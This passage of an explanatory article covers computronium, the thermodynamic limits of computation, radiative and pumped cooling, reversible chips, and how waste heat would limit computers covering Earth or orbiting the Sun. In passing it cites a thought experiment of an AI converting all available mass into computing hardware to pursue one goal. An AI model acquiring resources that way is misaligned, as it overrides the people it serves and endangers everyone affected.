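# Computronium and waste heat: would very large computers be built on planets or in orbit?

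## Why computing makes heat and how heat leaves

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as physics, or the available technology, allows. The term comes up in discussions of very large future computers, such as a solid block of computing matter, a planet covered in processors or a cloud of machines around the Sun. Like today's data centres, these computers would turn the energy they use into heat, which has to leave through a surface. How much a machine can compute therefore depends on how much power it can collect, how much heat it can shed and how much heat each operation produces. These quantities also matter for the AI safety question of whether an advanced AI seeking as much computation as possible would build on the Earth's surface or away from it.

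### Two meanings of computronium

The word "computronium" comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus built machines for running cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same simple rule, each depending only on the cells next to it. The idea is usually dated to 1991, when Toffoli and Margolus published a paper to which people often trace the phrase "programmable matter", as Ball (2014) notes in *programmable matter kicks off*. The word "computronium" appeared slightly earlier, in the title of Science News' *Computronium* (1990). Wiktionary's *computronium* entry quotes a line from that article in which Toffoli applies the name to a machine called CAM-8, a flexible "element" that could mimic all the others.

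*Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation* (Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues) quotes Toffoli's definition of programmable matter as a computer architecture that follows the resources and constraints of physical matter wherever they affect how efficiently the matter can compute. Roboticists now use the phrase instead for materials that change shape. *CAM-8* (Margolus 1993) describes a prototype with 64 megabytes of ordinary memory chips and about two million logic gates, comparable to a low-end workstation of the time. It updated about three billion one-bit cells per second. Its important feature was its layout, in which neighbouring regions of the simulated space could sit in neighbouring regions of hardware. Margolus held that only this kind of layout can reach the greatest density of computation that physics permits.

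The later, more ambitious meaning grew out of this one. In a 1992 passage that Wiktionary also quotes, Margolus asked whether engineers could refine computing power until they had "100% pure 'Computronium'". A few years later, in *Crystalline Computation*, Margolus imagined crystals of molecular-scale computing elements, a small chunk of which would outperform all the computers then in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the word to mean matter arranged optimally for computation. Writers on AI safety adopted the word because of what such a material might be used for. *Computronium* (JoshuaFox, 2012), a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to settle a mathematical conjecture, and which would convert all available mass into computing hardware to do it.

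Max Tegmark's *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) measures computronium by the number of elementary logical operations, such as bit flips, that it performs per second. That measure alone doesn't settle which arrangement of matter is "optimal". Because of the physics of heat, the best arrangement per kilogram need not be the best per joule or per square metre of cooling surface.

### What happens to one joule

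Transformers and power supplies in a data centre reduce the incoming electricity to the low voltage that chips need, and lose a few percent of the energy as heat. The rest reaches the chip, which computes by charging and discharging very small capacitors, namely its wires and the control electrodes of its transistors. To raise a wire of capacitance C from zero to the supply voltage V, the supply delivers an energy CV². Half of this heats the transistor through which the current flows. The wire stores the other half, which heats another transistor when the wire discharges back to zero.

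Almost all the energy a computer uses becomes heat. The answer to a calculation is a pattern of charges or magnetised spots, and the pattern for a correct proof holds no more energy than the pattern for gibberish. A little energy leaves as light in an optical fibre or as moving air behind a fan, but this too becomes heat once a detector absorbs the light and the air comes to rest. Because energy is conserved and a computer running steadily does not accumulate it, a computer that draws a megawatt must shed energy at the same rate.

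### The cost of erasing a bit

All this describes the chips that engineers happen to build. Whether any computer at temperature T must give off heat is another matter, and John von Neumann raised it in lectures in 1948. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, trace the answer to Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it throws information away. For one bit the minimum, now called the Landauer limit, is

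kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Erasing a bit puts it in one particular state, whichever of two states it was in before. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two different pasts into one present; from the exact state of everything now, one could in principle work out what came before. The difference between the old 0 and the old 1 therefore cannot vanish. It passes into the disorderly motion of atoms in the surroundings and raises their entropy by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means adding at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) points out that the 2 in the formula is the number of possible states before the erasure divided by the number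 after it. The principle requires heat only for reducing two possible states to one, not for keeping a bit in memory.

Experiments now support the principle, which physicists disputed for decades. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the earliest experiment, in which a tiny particle could rest in either of two wells, the left representing 0 and the right representing 1. The experimenters erased the bit by moving the particle into a chosen well, wherever it had started. The average heat fell towards kT ln 2 as they worked more slowly. Faster erasure releases extra heat, and *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) states that this extra heat is usually inversely proportional to the time the erasure takes, so halving the time doubles it. A computer that runs at a useful speed will therefore release somewhat more than kT ln 2 for each bit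 it erases.

The limit applies only to operations that discard information. Bennett and Landauer concluded in Scientific American's *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985) that a logic step in itself seems to require no minimum energy. This leaves room for reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

Particles in wells are quite different from working electronics. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon DRAM cell, which uses one transistor and one capacitor to store a bit in most computers' main memory. Their sensor could count single electrons on the capacitor, and they read one or more surplus electrons as 1 and zero or fewer as 0. They erased the cell repeatedly at about 300 K (1,998 times at one setting), slowly enough that speed should not have added any heat. The heat still exceeded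 the Landauer limit at every setting, and it increased as they reduced the error rate.

Shimizu and colleagues explain that a capacitor has only one resting point for a given voltage, whereas the particle in the earlier experiment had two. The charge that represents a 0 or a 1 sits away from that resting point, so when the erasure begins, it runs back and gives up its energy as heat, however gradually the voltage changes. They expect the same constraint across much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. In their model, the heat at the setting just mentioned is about six times the Landauer limit. That is a small factor, but a commercial memory has to fail far less often than this cell did, so it would give off more heat. Reaching the limit will probably take a different kind of device, not just a smaller version of the present one.

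### How far present chips are from the limit

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, estimates that AI chips perform about 10¹³ floating-point operations per joule. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Each one therefore uses about 10⁻¹³ joules, about 35 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 K.

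But one FLOP involves many bit operations, so that ratio overstates the room for improvement. If two eight-bit numbers go in and one eight-bit number comes out, at least eight bits are lost. Forethought allows a little more for the steps in between and rounds to ten erasures per FLOP. An ideal chip that erased bits in the ordinary way could then reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, three million times (about 6.5 orders of magnitude) better than the chips of 2025. Forethought expects the current type of chip to deliver about two of those orders of magnitude, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch that a 200-fold improvement remains.

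Ten erasures per FLOP is an optimistic assumption. An ordinary eight-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information, so a chip that kept such circuits would have a minimum energy use at least ten times that of the ideal chip. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that modern computers use a billion times the Landauer limit (nine factors of ten). If that means energy per bit, it would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules, thirty times what Forethought gives for an entire FLOP, so it cannot apply to arithmetic on a recent AI chip. It may be right for computers in general, which use much of their energy for moving data and for overheads. For AI arithmetic, a gap of six to seven factors of ten is the better estimate, and the true gap is more likely to be smaller than larger.

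### Three ways for heat to leave

Inside a machine, heat travels first by conduction. Fast-moving atoms jostle slower ones, passing energy from the hot side of a solid to the cold side without the solid moving. The heat flow increases with the temperature difference and decreases with the thickness of the material, which is why a chip sits directly against a metal plate and why the middle of a thick block is hard to cool.

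Convection is heat carried by a moving fluid. Water flows past the metal plate, warms up and carries the heat away. One litre of water per second, warmed by ten degrees, removes about 42 kilowatts.

Radiation needs no material at all. Every warm surface gives off electromagnetic waves, mostly infrared light at everyday temperatures, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates

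σT⁴ watts per square metre

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K this is about 459 watts per square metre. At 373 K, the boiling point of water, it is about 1,100. Real surfaces radiate somewhat less than black ones, and a flat panel has two faces to radiate from.

A black surface at 300 K would need an area of about 91 square metres to remove as much heat as that litre of water per second, even with no warm surroundings radiating back at it. Surroundings at 290 K radiate about 401 watts per square metre back at the surface, leaving a net loss of only 58. A computer on the ground therefore relies on air and water for nearly all its cooling.

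Air and water only move the heat to another part of the planet. The river that cools a data centre is warmer downstream, and the air above a cooling tower is warmer than the air around it. The planet as a whole loses almost all its heat by radiation, because space has nothing to conduct or carry heat away and the little gas that leaks from the atmosphere takes very little energy with it. A computer covering the Earth's surface would therefore face the same T⁴ law as a satellite, without the cold reservoir that the Earth provides for a single building.

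### Putting the two laws together

Now take a machine that works exactly at the Landauer limit and sheds its heat from a black radiator at temperature T. Each square metre gets rid of σT⁴ joules per second, and each erasure produces kT ln 2 joules. Dividing one by the other gives the number of erasures per second that a square metre of radiator can support:

σT⁴ / (kT ln 2) = σT³ / (k ln 2)

At 300 K, one square metre of ideal radiator can emit the heat from about 1.6 × 10²³ bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit. This rate grows as the cube of the temperature, while the number of erasures possible per joule, 1/(kT ln 2), falls as 1/T.

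| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated (W/m²) | Erasures per joule | Erasures per second per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 K | 5.7 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 300 K | 459 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 373 K | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 600 K | 7,350 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

A hotter computer does more computation per square metre but less per joule, so the best temperature depends on whether surface area or energy is scarcer. With a fixed power supply, halving the temperature doubles the computation but requires sixteen times the radiator area. A builder with plenty of power but a fixed surface area should run the computer as hot as the hardware can stand.

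Refrigerating the chips does not lower the minimum energy per erasure, because that minimum depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves the computer. Suppose a perfect heat pump moves heat from cold chips to a warmer radiator. Each erasure produces less heat at the chip, but the pump needs work to move that heat, and the heat and work add up to exactly kT ln 2, where T is the radiator's temperature.

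The T³ rule holds only at the Landauer limit. Today's chips use about the same energy per operation at any temperature, so the computation that a square metre of radiator can support rises as T⁴ until the chips get too hot to work reliably. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a square metre of radiator at 300 K supports about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the Landauer limit, with ten erasures per FLOP, it would support about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second.

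### Yardsticks

Designs as different as a block on a table and a cloud of collectors around the Sun can be compared by their power, radiating area, temperature and operations per second. The power collected, in watts, sets the total amount of heat. The radiating area is the surface from which that heat escapes, and it may be much smaller than the surface inside the machine. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) shows that the computing rate of ordinary, bit-erasing machines grows with their outer surface, not their volume. The radiator's temperature determines how much power a given area can radiate. Operations per second measure the output, and the figure depends heavily on whether it counts bit erasures or FLOPs and whether it assumes present or ideal chips.

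Signal delay is the time a message takes to cross the machine. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and Margolus concluded that parts of a computation that must communicate quickly have to be close together. But cooling is easier when the machine is spread out, because it has more surface. Mass is the material that builders must mine, shape and perhaps launch, including the collectors and radiators as well as the chips.

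## A solid block of computing matter

The simplest design for a very large computer is a solid ball of computronium. Let its radius be R, and let every cubic metre of it turn q watts into heat. The ball then produces (4/3)πR³q watts, all of which must leave through a surface of 4πR² square metres. Dividing the heat by the area gives the flux, the number of watts that cross each square metre of surface:

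qR/3

A ball twice as wide therefore has twice the flux. If the surface can pass at most F watts per square metre, the largest possible radius is

3F/q

### A rack without pumps or fans

An AI rack is a cabinet full of AI chips. In round numbers, a dense rack might be 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.3 metres high, and draw 100 kilowatts. Its volume is about 1.5 cubic metres, so q is about 65 kilowatts per cubic metre.

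A ball with the rack's power density, cooled only by radiation at 300 K (F = 459 watts per square metre), could have a radius of at most 2.1 centimetres. At that size, about that of a table-tennis ball, it would run on 2.6 watts. A flat slab that radiates from both faces could be at most 2F/q thick, or 1.4 centimetres, but it could extend sideways without limit, so a builder who relies on radiation will end up making sheets.

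Running hotter helps only to a limited extent. The cabinet has about nine square metres of outer surface, which would have to reach about 660 K to radiate 100 kilowatts. That temperature would destroy silicon chips. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considered sturdier molecular machinery that might survive 1,000 K. At that temperature, his formula gives a largest radius of 170 kilometres divided by q, the power density in watts per cubic metre. For the rack's power density, this is 2.6 metres. At 600 K, where simulated molecular gears may begin to fail, the largest radius is 34 centimetres.

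By the same formula, to stay at 300 K an Earth-sized ball could produce only about 0.2 milliwatts of heat per cubic metre, some 300 million times less than the rack. Either nearly all of it would sit idle, or its parts would have to compute while giving off almost no heat.

### Pumping the heat out

Heat from the middle of the ball also has to reach the surface. If it travels by conduction alone, the centre is hotter than the surface by qR²/6κ, where κ is the material's thermal conductivity. Even if the ball conducted heat as well as solid copper, the difference at the rack's power density would be 27 degrees for a radius of one metre and 2,700 degrees for ten metres, which is enough to melt copper.

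Pumped coolant solves this problem. Large pipes branch into smaller ones, as arteries do, until every chip has a channel beside it. Heat then has to travel only a few millimetres through solid material, however large the ball is. The rack needs about 2.4 litres of water per second if the water warms by ten degrees.

Coolant also raises F enormously. Suppose that the inlets take up a tenth of the ball's surface and the outlets another tenth, and that water flows through them at one metre per second and warms by ten degrees. Each square metre of the ball's surface can then pass 4.2 megawatts, about nine thousand times what it could radiate at 300 K. The largest radius grows by the same factor, to about 190 metres. But that radius is still 3F/q, so doubling it doubles the flux the surface must pass, and beyond some size the pipes at the surface can't carry any more water.

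The water only moves the heat out of the ball. This ball, less than 400 metres across, would produce about two terawatts. On Earth, a river or the sea might absorb that heat for a while. In a vacuum, the ball would need about 2,200 square kilometres of two-sided radiator panels at 300 K.

Folding the panels into a compact shape doesn't avoid this, because surfaces that face each other absorb each other's radiation. Earley points out that all the heat must eventually cross the convex surface that a tight wrapping around the machine would form. Fins cool a chip because moving air carries heat out from between them, but in a vacuum they help only as far as they enlarge that surface.

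Sandberg calls the sphere the worst possible shape for a radiator. He suggests cooling a planet-sized computer with a ring of large radiator sails in synchronous orbit, connected to the surface by pipes. This design spreads the machine out, which has its own drawback.

### Signal delay

The table gives how long light, the fastest possible signal, takes to cross each of three machines, and how many times a clock with a billion ticks per second would tick in that time. The last machine is a swarm of computers around the Sun with a radius of one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

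| Machine | Distance across | Crossing time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large room | 10 m | 33 nanoseconds | 33 |
| The Earth, straight through | 12,700 km | 0.04 seconds | 42 million |
| Swarm 1 AU in radius | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 1 trillion |

Real networks are slower because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables have to go round the Earth, so a message to the other side takes about a tenth of a second. Not every message goes all the way across, however. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the average delay between two random points in a ball of radius R as 36R/35c, just over half the longest delay, where c is the speed of light.

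How much the delay matters depends on the work. A machine that tests a trillion separate drug candidates can distribute them among its processors and wait for the results. But if each step of a calculation needed the previous step's result from the far side of the machine, the calculation would slow to one step per signal crossing.

Sandberg measures communication delay by dividing the time a signal needs to cross a system by the time one of its elements needs for a step. For a human brain the ratio is about one, because nerve signals and neurons are both slow. With signals travelling at the speed of light, a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. A faster mind would have to be smaller. To get around this limit, Sandberg proposes a hierarchy in which small local units do most of the work quickly and larger units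 coordinate them slowly. He thinks the human brain works this way.

### A Jupiter brain

A "Jupiter brain" is a single computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg sketches one called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like carbon 9,000 kilometres in radius with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much larger, because he estimates that the pressure at the centre would crush diamond once the radius passed about 9,760 kilometres.

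Zeus consists of processing nodes 0.3 millimetres across, small enough for light to cross one in a single step of a trillionth of a second. Most links join neighbouring nodes. Only about one in a hundred is long, but the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg therefore puts the nodes in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick and fills the interior with optical connections. This also helps with cooling, because the parts that produce heat are close to the surface.

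Zeus is designed to run at 4 K, one degree above the background temperature of space. Its surface is twice the Earth's, but at that temperature it can radiate only about ten gigawatts of heat, roughly the output of ten large power stations. Erasing a bit takes so little energy at 4 K that this still allows 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second.

Sandberg's figure of 5 × 10³⁷ nodes can't be right, since the volumes he gives have room for only about 5 × 10²⁸. If each of those 5 × 10²⁸ nodes took one step every trillionth of a second, Zeus would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ steps per second. It could then erase at most one bit for every 200 million steps.

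Sandberg also describes a swarm of collectors and computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It could erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second, thirty trillion times as many as Zeus, but an average message between its parts would take 660 seconds, compared with a few hundredths of a second in Zeus. He suggests that one civilisation might use both, storing information in cold, dense bodies and processing it in the swarm.

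### How reversible computing changes the scaling

Zeus makes sense only if a computer can take millions of steps without erasing anything, which ordinary chips can't do. Sandberg gives the example of a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times per second. If every switch erased a bit at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would release 2.8 megawatts even at the Landauer limit, and the material would vaporise.

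Reversible computing reduces the heat that each operation produces. A conventional chip wastes half of CV² when it charges a wire because it applies the full voltage at once. If the supply instead raises the voltage gradually, over a time τ much longer than the circuit's natural charging time τ₀, the heat falls to roughly CV² × τ₀/τ, so doubling the time halves the heat. When the wire discharges, a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, can recover most of the charge for the next step.

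Slower charging does not lower the Landauer limit, so the logic must also be reversible, with each operation keeping enough information for the machine to run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. The machine computes the answer, copies it, and then runs in reverse to clear its working memory. According to Sandberg, this requires some extra memory, but the running time grows only in proportion to the original.

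Now fill a machine of width D with reversible devices. Their number grows as D³. If each device runs at f steps per second, and the heat per step is proportional to f, then each device produces heat at a rate proportional to f². The whole machine produces D³f², and its surface can remove an amount that grows as D². Setting these equal gives

f ∝ D^(−1/2)

and the total number of operations per second is

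D³ × D^(−1/2) = D^2.5

The computing rate of a machine that erases bits at every step grows only as D². If both machines become ten times wider, the irreversible one does 100 times as much work and the reversible one does 316 times as much. But the reversible machine needs a thousand times as many devices, each running at about a third of its former speed. That is a poor use of material where material is scarcer than cooling surface.

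Michael Frank derived this scaling in the 1990s. Earley later proved that it is the best possible for any sustained computation, classical or quantum. For a general shape, Earley wrote it as √(AV), where A is the area of the convex surface and V is the volume inside it. Gravity weakens the advantage for machines of astronomical size, and Earley estimates that the advantage disappears at around the size of the visible universe.

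Earley notes in the second part of the same work that reversible machines outperform irreversible ones only above a threshold size. The formulas in *Limit of Processing Rate in Reversible Machines* give a threshold width of FbV/S², where F is the entropy that a unit of surface can remove per second, V is the volume of one device, b measures how much entropy a reversible device produces at a given speed, and S is the entropy that an irreversible device produces per step. Better cooling raises the threshold because it helps the irreversible machine more. The threshold falls steeply as the irreversible devices become more wasteful. According to Earley, it can be below a nanometre for ideal devices, so in principle nearly any useful machine would gain from being reversible.

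### Errors still have to go

No machine runs perfectly, however, and correcting an error erases information because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. Earley recalls a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which billiard balls compute by bouncing off one another without friction. Bennett calculated that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would pull on the balls enough to randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions.

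A machine can make such errors rare by storing each bit in a deep energy well, a state that takes a lot of energy to leave. Deep wells don't waste energy as long as the machine recovers it. The chance that heat knocks a bit out of a well of depth E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). Sandberg puts the depth for molecular bonds at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which makes the factor about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K. A device that ran that risk a trillion times per second would fail about thirty times per second. At 100 K, it would fail about once in a trillion years. This drop in errors is a strong reason to run large reversible computers cold.

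Low temperatures don't prevent errors caused by cosmic rays or faulty programs. A computer also cannot undo what it learns from an unpredictable outside world, so it must eventually store that information or use energy to erase it. Sandberg concludes that large reversible machines would still need some energy, though fairly little, to correct errors, repair damage and deal with their surroundings.

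Earley's proof accounts for errors, and the D^2.5 scaling still holds. The quantum version depends on checking for errors very often. Over a short enough interval, the chance of an error grows as the square of the interval, so halving the interval quarters the chance per check and halves the errors per second. If a machine can't check fast enough to benefit, its scaling drops back to D². Earley also describes a version that uses molecular computers, whose parts jostle at random with a slight bias towards the next step. Nobody has built a large computer of either kind.

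### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Working hardware is at a much earlier stage. Earley is now chief technology officer of Vaire, a company founded in London in 2021 to make reversible chips, and Frank has worked on its designs. In May 2025 the company claimed, based on early tests, that many computations might need only half as much electricity, but Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that nobody had yet verified this independently.

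The first chip used a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind the leading AI chips. Earley told eeNews Europe that most of the engineering effort had gone into the resonator, while the logic consisted of simple shift registers and adders. Vaire intended its second chip to focus on the logic and compete on performance, power and area.

According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the Ice River test chip used about 30 percent less energy in August 2025 than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. If these factors are a conventional circuit's energy use divided by the new circuit's, the adder saved 29 percent, which agrees with Science News. The capacitor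 array saved 44 percent, which is closer to the company's earlier claim, but it only stores charge and does no computation.

Slower chips would save more energy. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy to a quarter. This is true of power, the energy used per second, but the energy per step only halves. Two chips at half speed would do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity, which is attractive if chips are cheap and electricity is expensive. They could also sit closer together without overheating.

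TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* judged Ice River unlikely to win over the companies that run the largest data centres. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's silicon as proof of concept in April 2026. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, but it has an interest in that forecast. A 30 percent saving also closes very little of the gap between present AI chips and the Landauer limit, which is six or seven orders of magnitude. Ice River does show that a silicon circuit can recover more energy than the recovery process uses.

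### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Physics also limits how fast matter can change from one state to another, whether or not it gives off heat. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what this means for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". Quantum mechanics allows a system with average energy E to perform at most

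2E/πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd lets the laptop use all the energy in its mass, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

To use all the memory that physics permits, about 10³¹ bits, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at 5.87 × 10⁸ K. Lloyd compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion.

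Lloyd assumes that the operations are reversible, so only the errors produce heat. At that temperature the laptop, a one-litre cube, can radiate away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so it must make no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun, and would use up the energy of its entire mass in less than a billionth of a second. He concludes that it would have to run more slowly than the quantum limit allows.

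He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and performs 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or about 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. A one-litre cube at 300 K radiates about 28 watts, enough for 10²² erasures per second at the Landauer limit. The machine would therefore overheat if it erased more than one bit in every 10¹⁸ operations. Pumping water through it at the rate assumed for the large ball would allow about 10²⁶ erasures per second, which is still 10¹⁴ times lower than the rate of operations that the atoms would allow.

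## An Earth covered with computers

Computers covering the whole Earth would have to radiate their heat to space because, unlike a single data centre, they would have no cooler surroundings to pass it to. The Earth's surface already has to shed the heat it receives from the Sun.

### The planet's heat balance

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts, so the average over the whole globe, day and night, is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air, ice and ground reflect about 30 percent of this, a fraction called the albedo. The Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and radiates almost exactly as much.

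A black surface would radiate that amount at 255 K. The Earth's surface averages 288 K because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared light from the ground and send part of it back down. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance with one equation:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the incoming sunlight, A is the albedo, T is the surface temperature and Q is the waste heat that people add per square metre. The factor τ represents the greenhouse effect and must be about 0.61 to match the present Earth.

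All human activity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which makes Q about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating that human greenhouse gases cause. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That is 0.3 percent of human power use and one two-millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Human heat release varies by region. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives averages of 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, which is up to 40 percent of the local heating effect of carbon dioxide.

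### Redirected heat and added heat

How much a computer warms the planet depends on where its power comes from. Suppose a solar panel covers ground that would have absorbed the same sunlight. The panel turns a fifth of the light into electricity, and a computer somewhere else turns the electricity into heat. The ground under the panel receives that much less heat, so the total for the planet stays the same. Wind power also uses energy that would soon have become heat.

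Coal, uranium and fusion fuel add heat to the Earth, because their energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Generating a joule of electricity in a nuclear power station and using it in a computer releases about three joules of heat. Sunlight that a satellite collects and beams down also adds heat, since it would otherwise have missed the Earth.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson likewise wrote in a 2008 article that using sunlight that reaches the Earth naturally adds no heat, but using sunlight from collectors in space does. A reader quotes the article in a comment on the blog post *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008).

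Solar power can also add heat, because solar panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel that replaces a surface with an albedo of 0.3 adds 0.3 joules of heat for every joule of sunlight it absorbs. They treat this as a minimum, since it assumes that the panel turns all the light into electricity. A panel with an efficiency of 20 percent would add 1.5 joules of heat per joule of electricity, half the figure for the nuclear power station. Panels over dark ocean or forest would add almost no extra heat.

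A first estimate assumes that a computer-covered Earth runs on its own sunlight. About 185 watts per square metre reach the surface after clouds and air reflect or absorb the rest. Panels that covered all land and sea and were 20 percent efficient would produce about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, some 340,000 times what data centres use now. They would leave no light for plants, and they would absorb most of the sunlight that the ground and sea now reflect back to space, about 23 watts per square metre. By the equation above, this extra heat would warm the surface by up to seven degrees.

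### Adding one percent

If the power came from fusion or satellites, and the added heat equalled one percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the heat would amount to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. This is about 60 times all present human power use and 22,000 times the power of present data centres. It would be enough to run one of the 100-kilowatt racks described earlier on every four hectares of land and sea.

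Radiation rises as T⁴, so a planet's absolute temperature has to rise by only a quarter of a percent for it to radiate one percent more heat. Earth's surface would warm by 0.7 degrees. Balbi and Lingam checked their version of this formula against climate simulations for regions where waste heat might reach 1.2 watts per square metre by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulations.

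The formula underestimates the warming partly because it holds the greenhouse effect and the albedo fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and warmer seas have less ice to reflect sunlight. Climate scientists usually measure these feedbacks by the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 4 watts per square metre of extra heat and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C (likely range 2.5 to 4 °C). If waste heat acts in the same way, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8 °C of warming, more than twice the formula's result. Much of it would arrive over centuries, as the deep ocean warmed.

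Zhu and Zhu argue that AI could offset its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. They imagine one joule of computing that eliminates ten joules of inefficiency. That might work at the present scale, but even if AI eliminated every other human use of energy, it would free up only 2 × 10¹³ watts, a sixtieth of the amount in this example.

### The runaway greenhouse threshold

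The water vapour feedback also limits how much heat a wet planet can lose. When the air is full of vapour, infrared light from the ground can't get through it. The light that escapes comes from a layer high in the atmosphere, above which there is too little vapour to block it. The temperature of that layer depends mostly on the properties of water and hardly at all on how hot the ground is. As the surface warms, the radiation to space therefore levels off at about 280 to 300 watts per square metre.

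The Earth already radiates 238 watts per square metre, so it can radiate only 42 to 62 more before reaching the limit, or 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ watts over its whole surface. A planet that takes in more than the limit enters a runaway greenhouse, in which it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated and its surface is above 1,000 K, hot enough to radiate through the vapour at shorter wavelengths.

The exact threshold is uncertain. Dry air, such as that over the subtropical deserts, lets out more infrared light than saturated air, which would raise the threshold. Thicker clouds might also raise it by reflecting more sunlight. Melting ice and extra vapour would lower it, because the Earth would then absorb more sunlight.

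Balbi and Lingam use two milder thresholds. The first is six degrees of rapid warming, which they say might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The second is the "moist greenhouse" at about 330 K, when so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that a planet can lose its water to space. By their equation, reaching 330 K requires about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts of added heat, three times as much as the runaway estimate. The two figures are inconsistent because the equation keeps τ fixed. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their temperatures are probably too low and their dates therefore too late.

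AI chips in 2025 performed 10¹³ operations per joule. At that efficiency, 3 × 10¹⁶ watts would support about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second. Earth could not keep liquid oceans at much higher power, and keeping the climate comfortable would require much less power.

### When waste heat would matter

People worried about waste heat before they worried about AI. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat humans produce would rival heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That would require energy use to grow by about 5 percent a year.

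The most dramatic recent date comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. Their model starts from world energy production of 633 exajoules a year, about 20 terawatts, and lets it grow at a constant rate r. If P is the added heat that would bring the surface to 373 K, and D is the starting demand, the limit arrives after

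ln(P/D) / r

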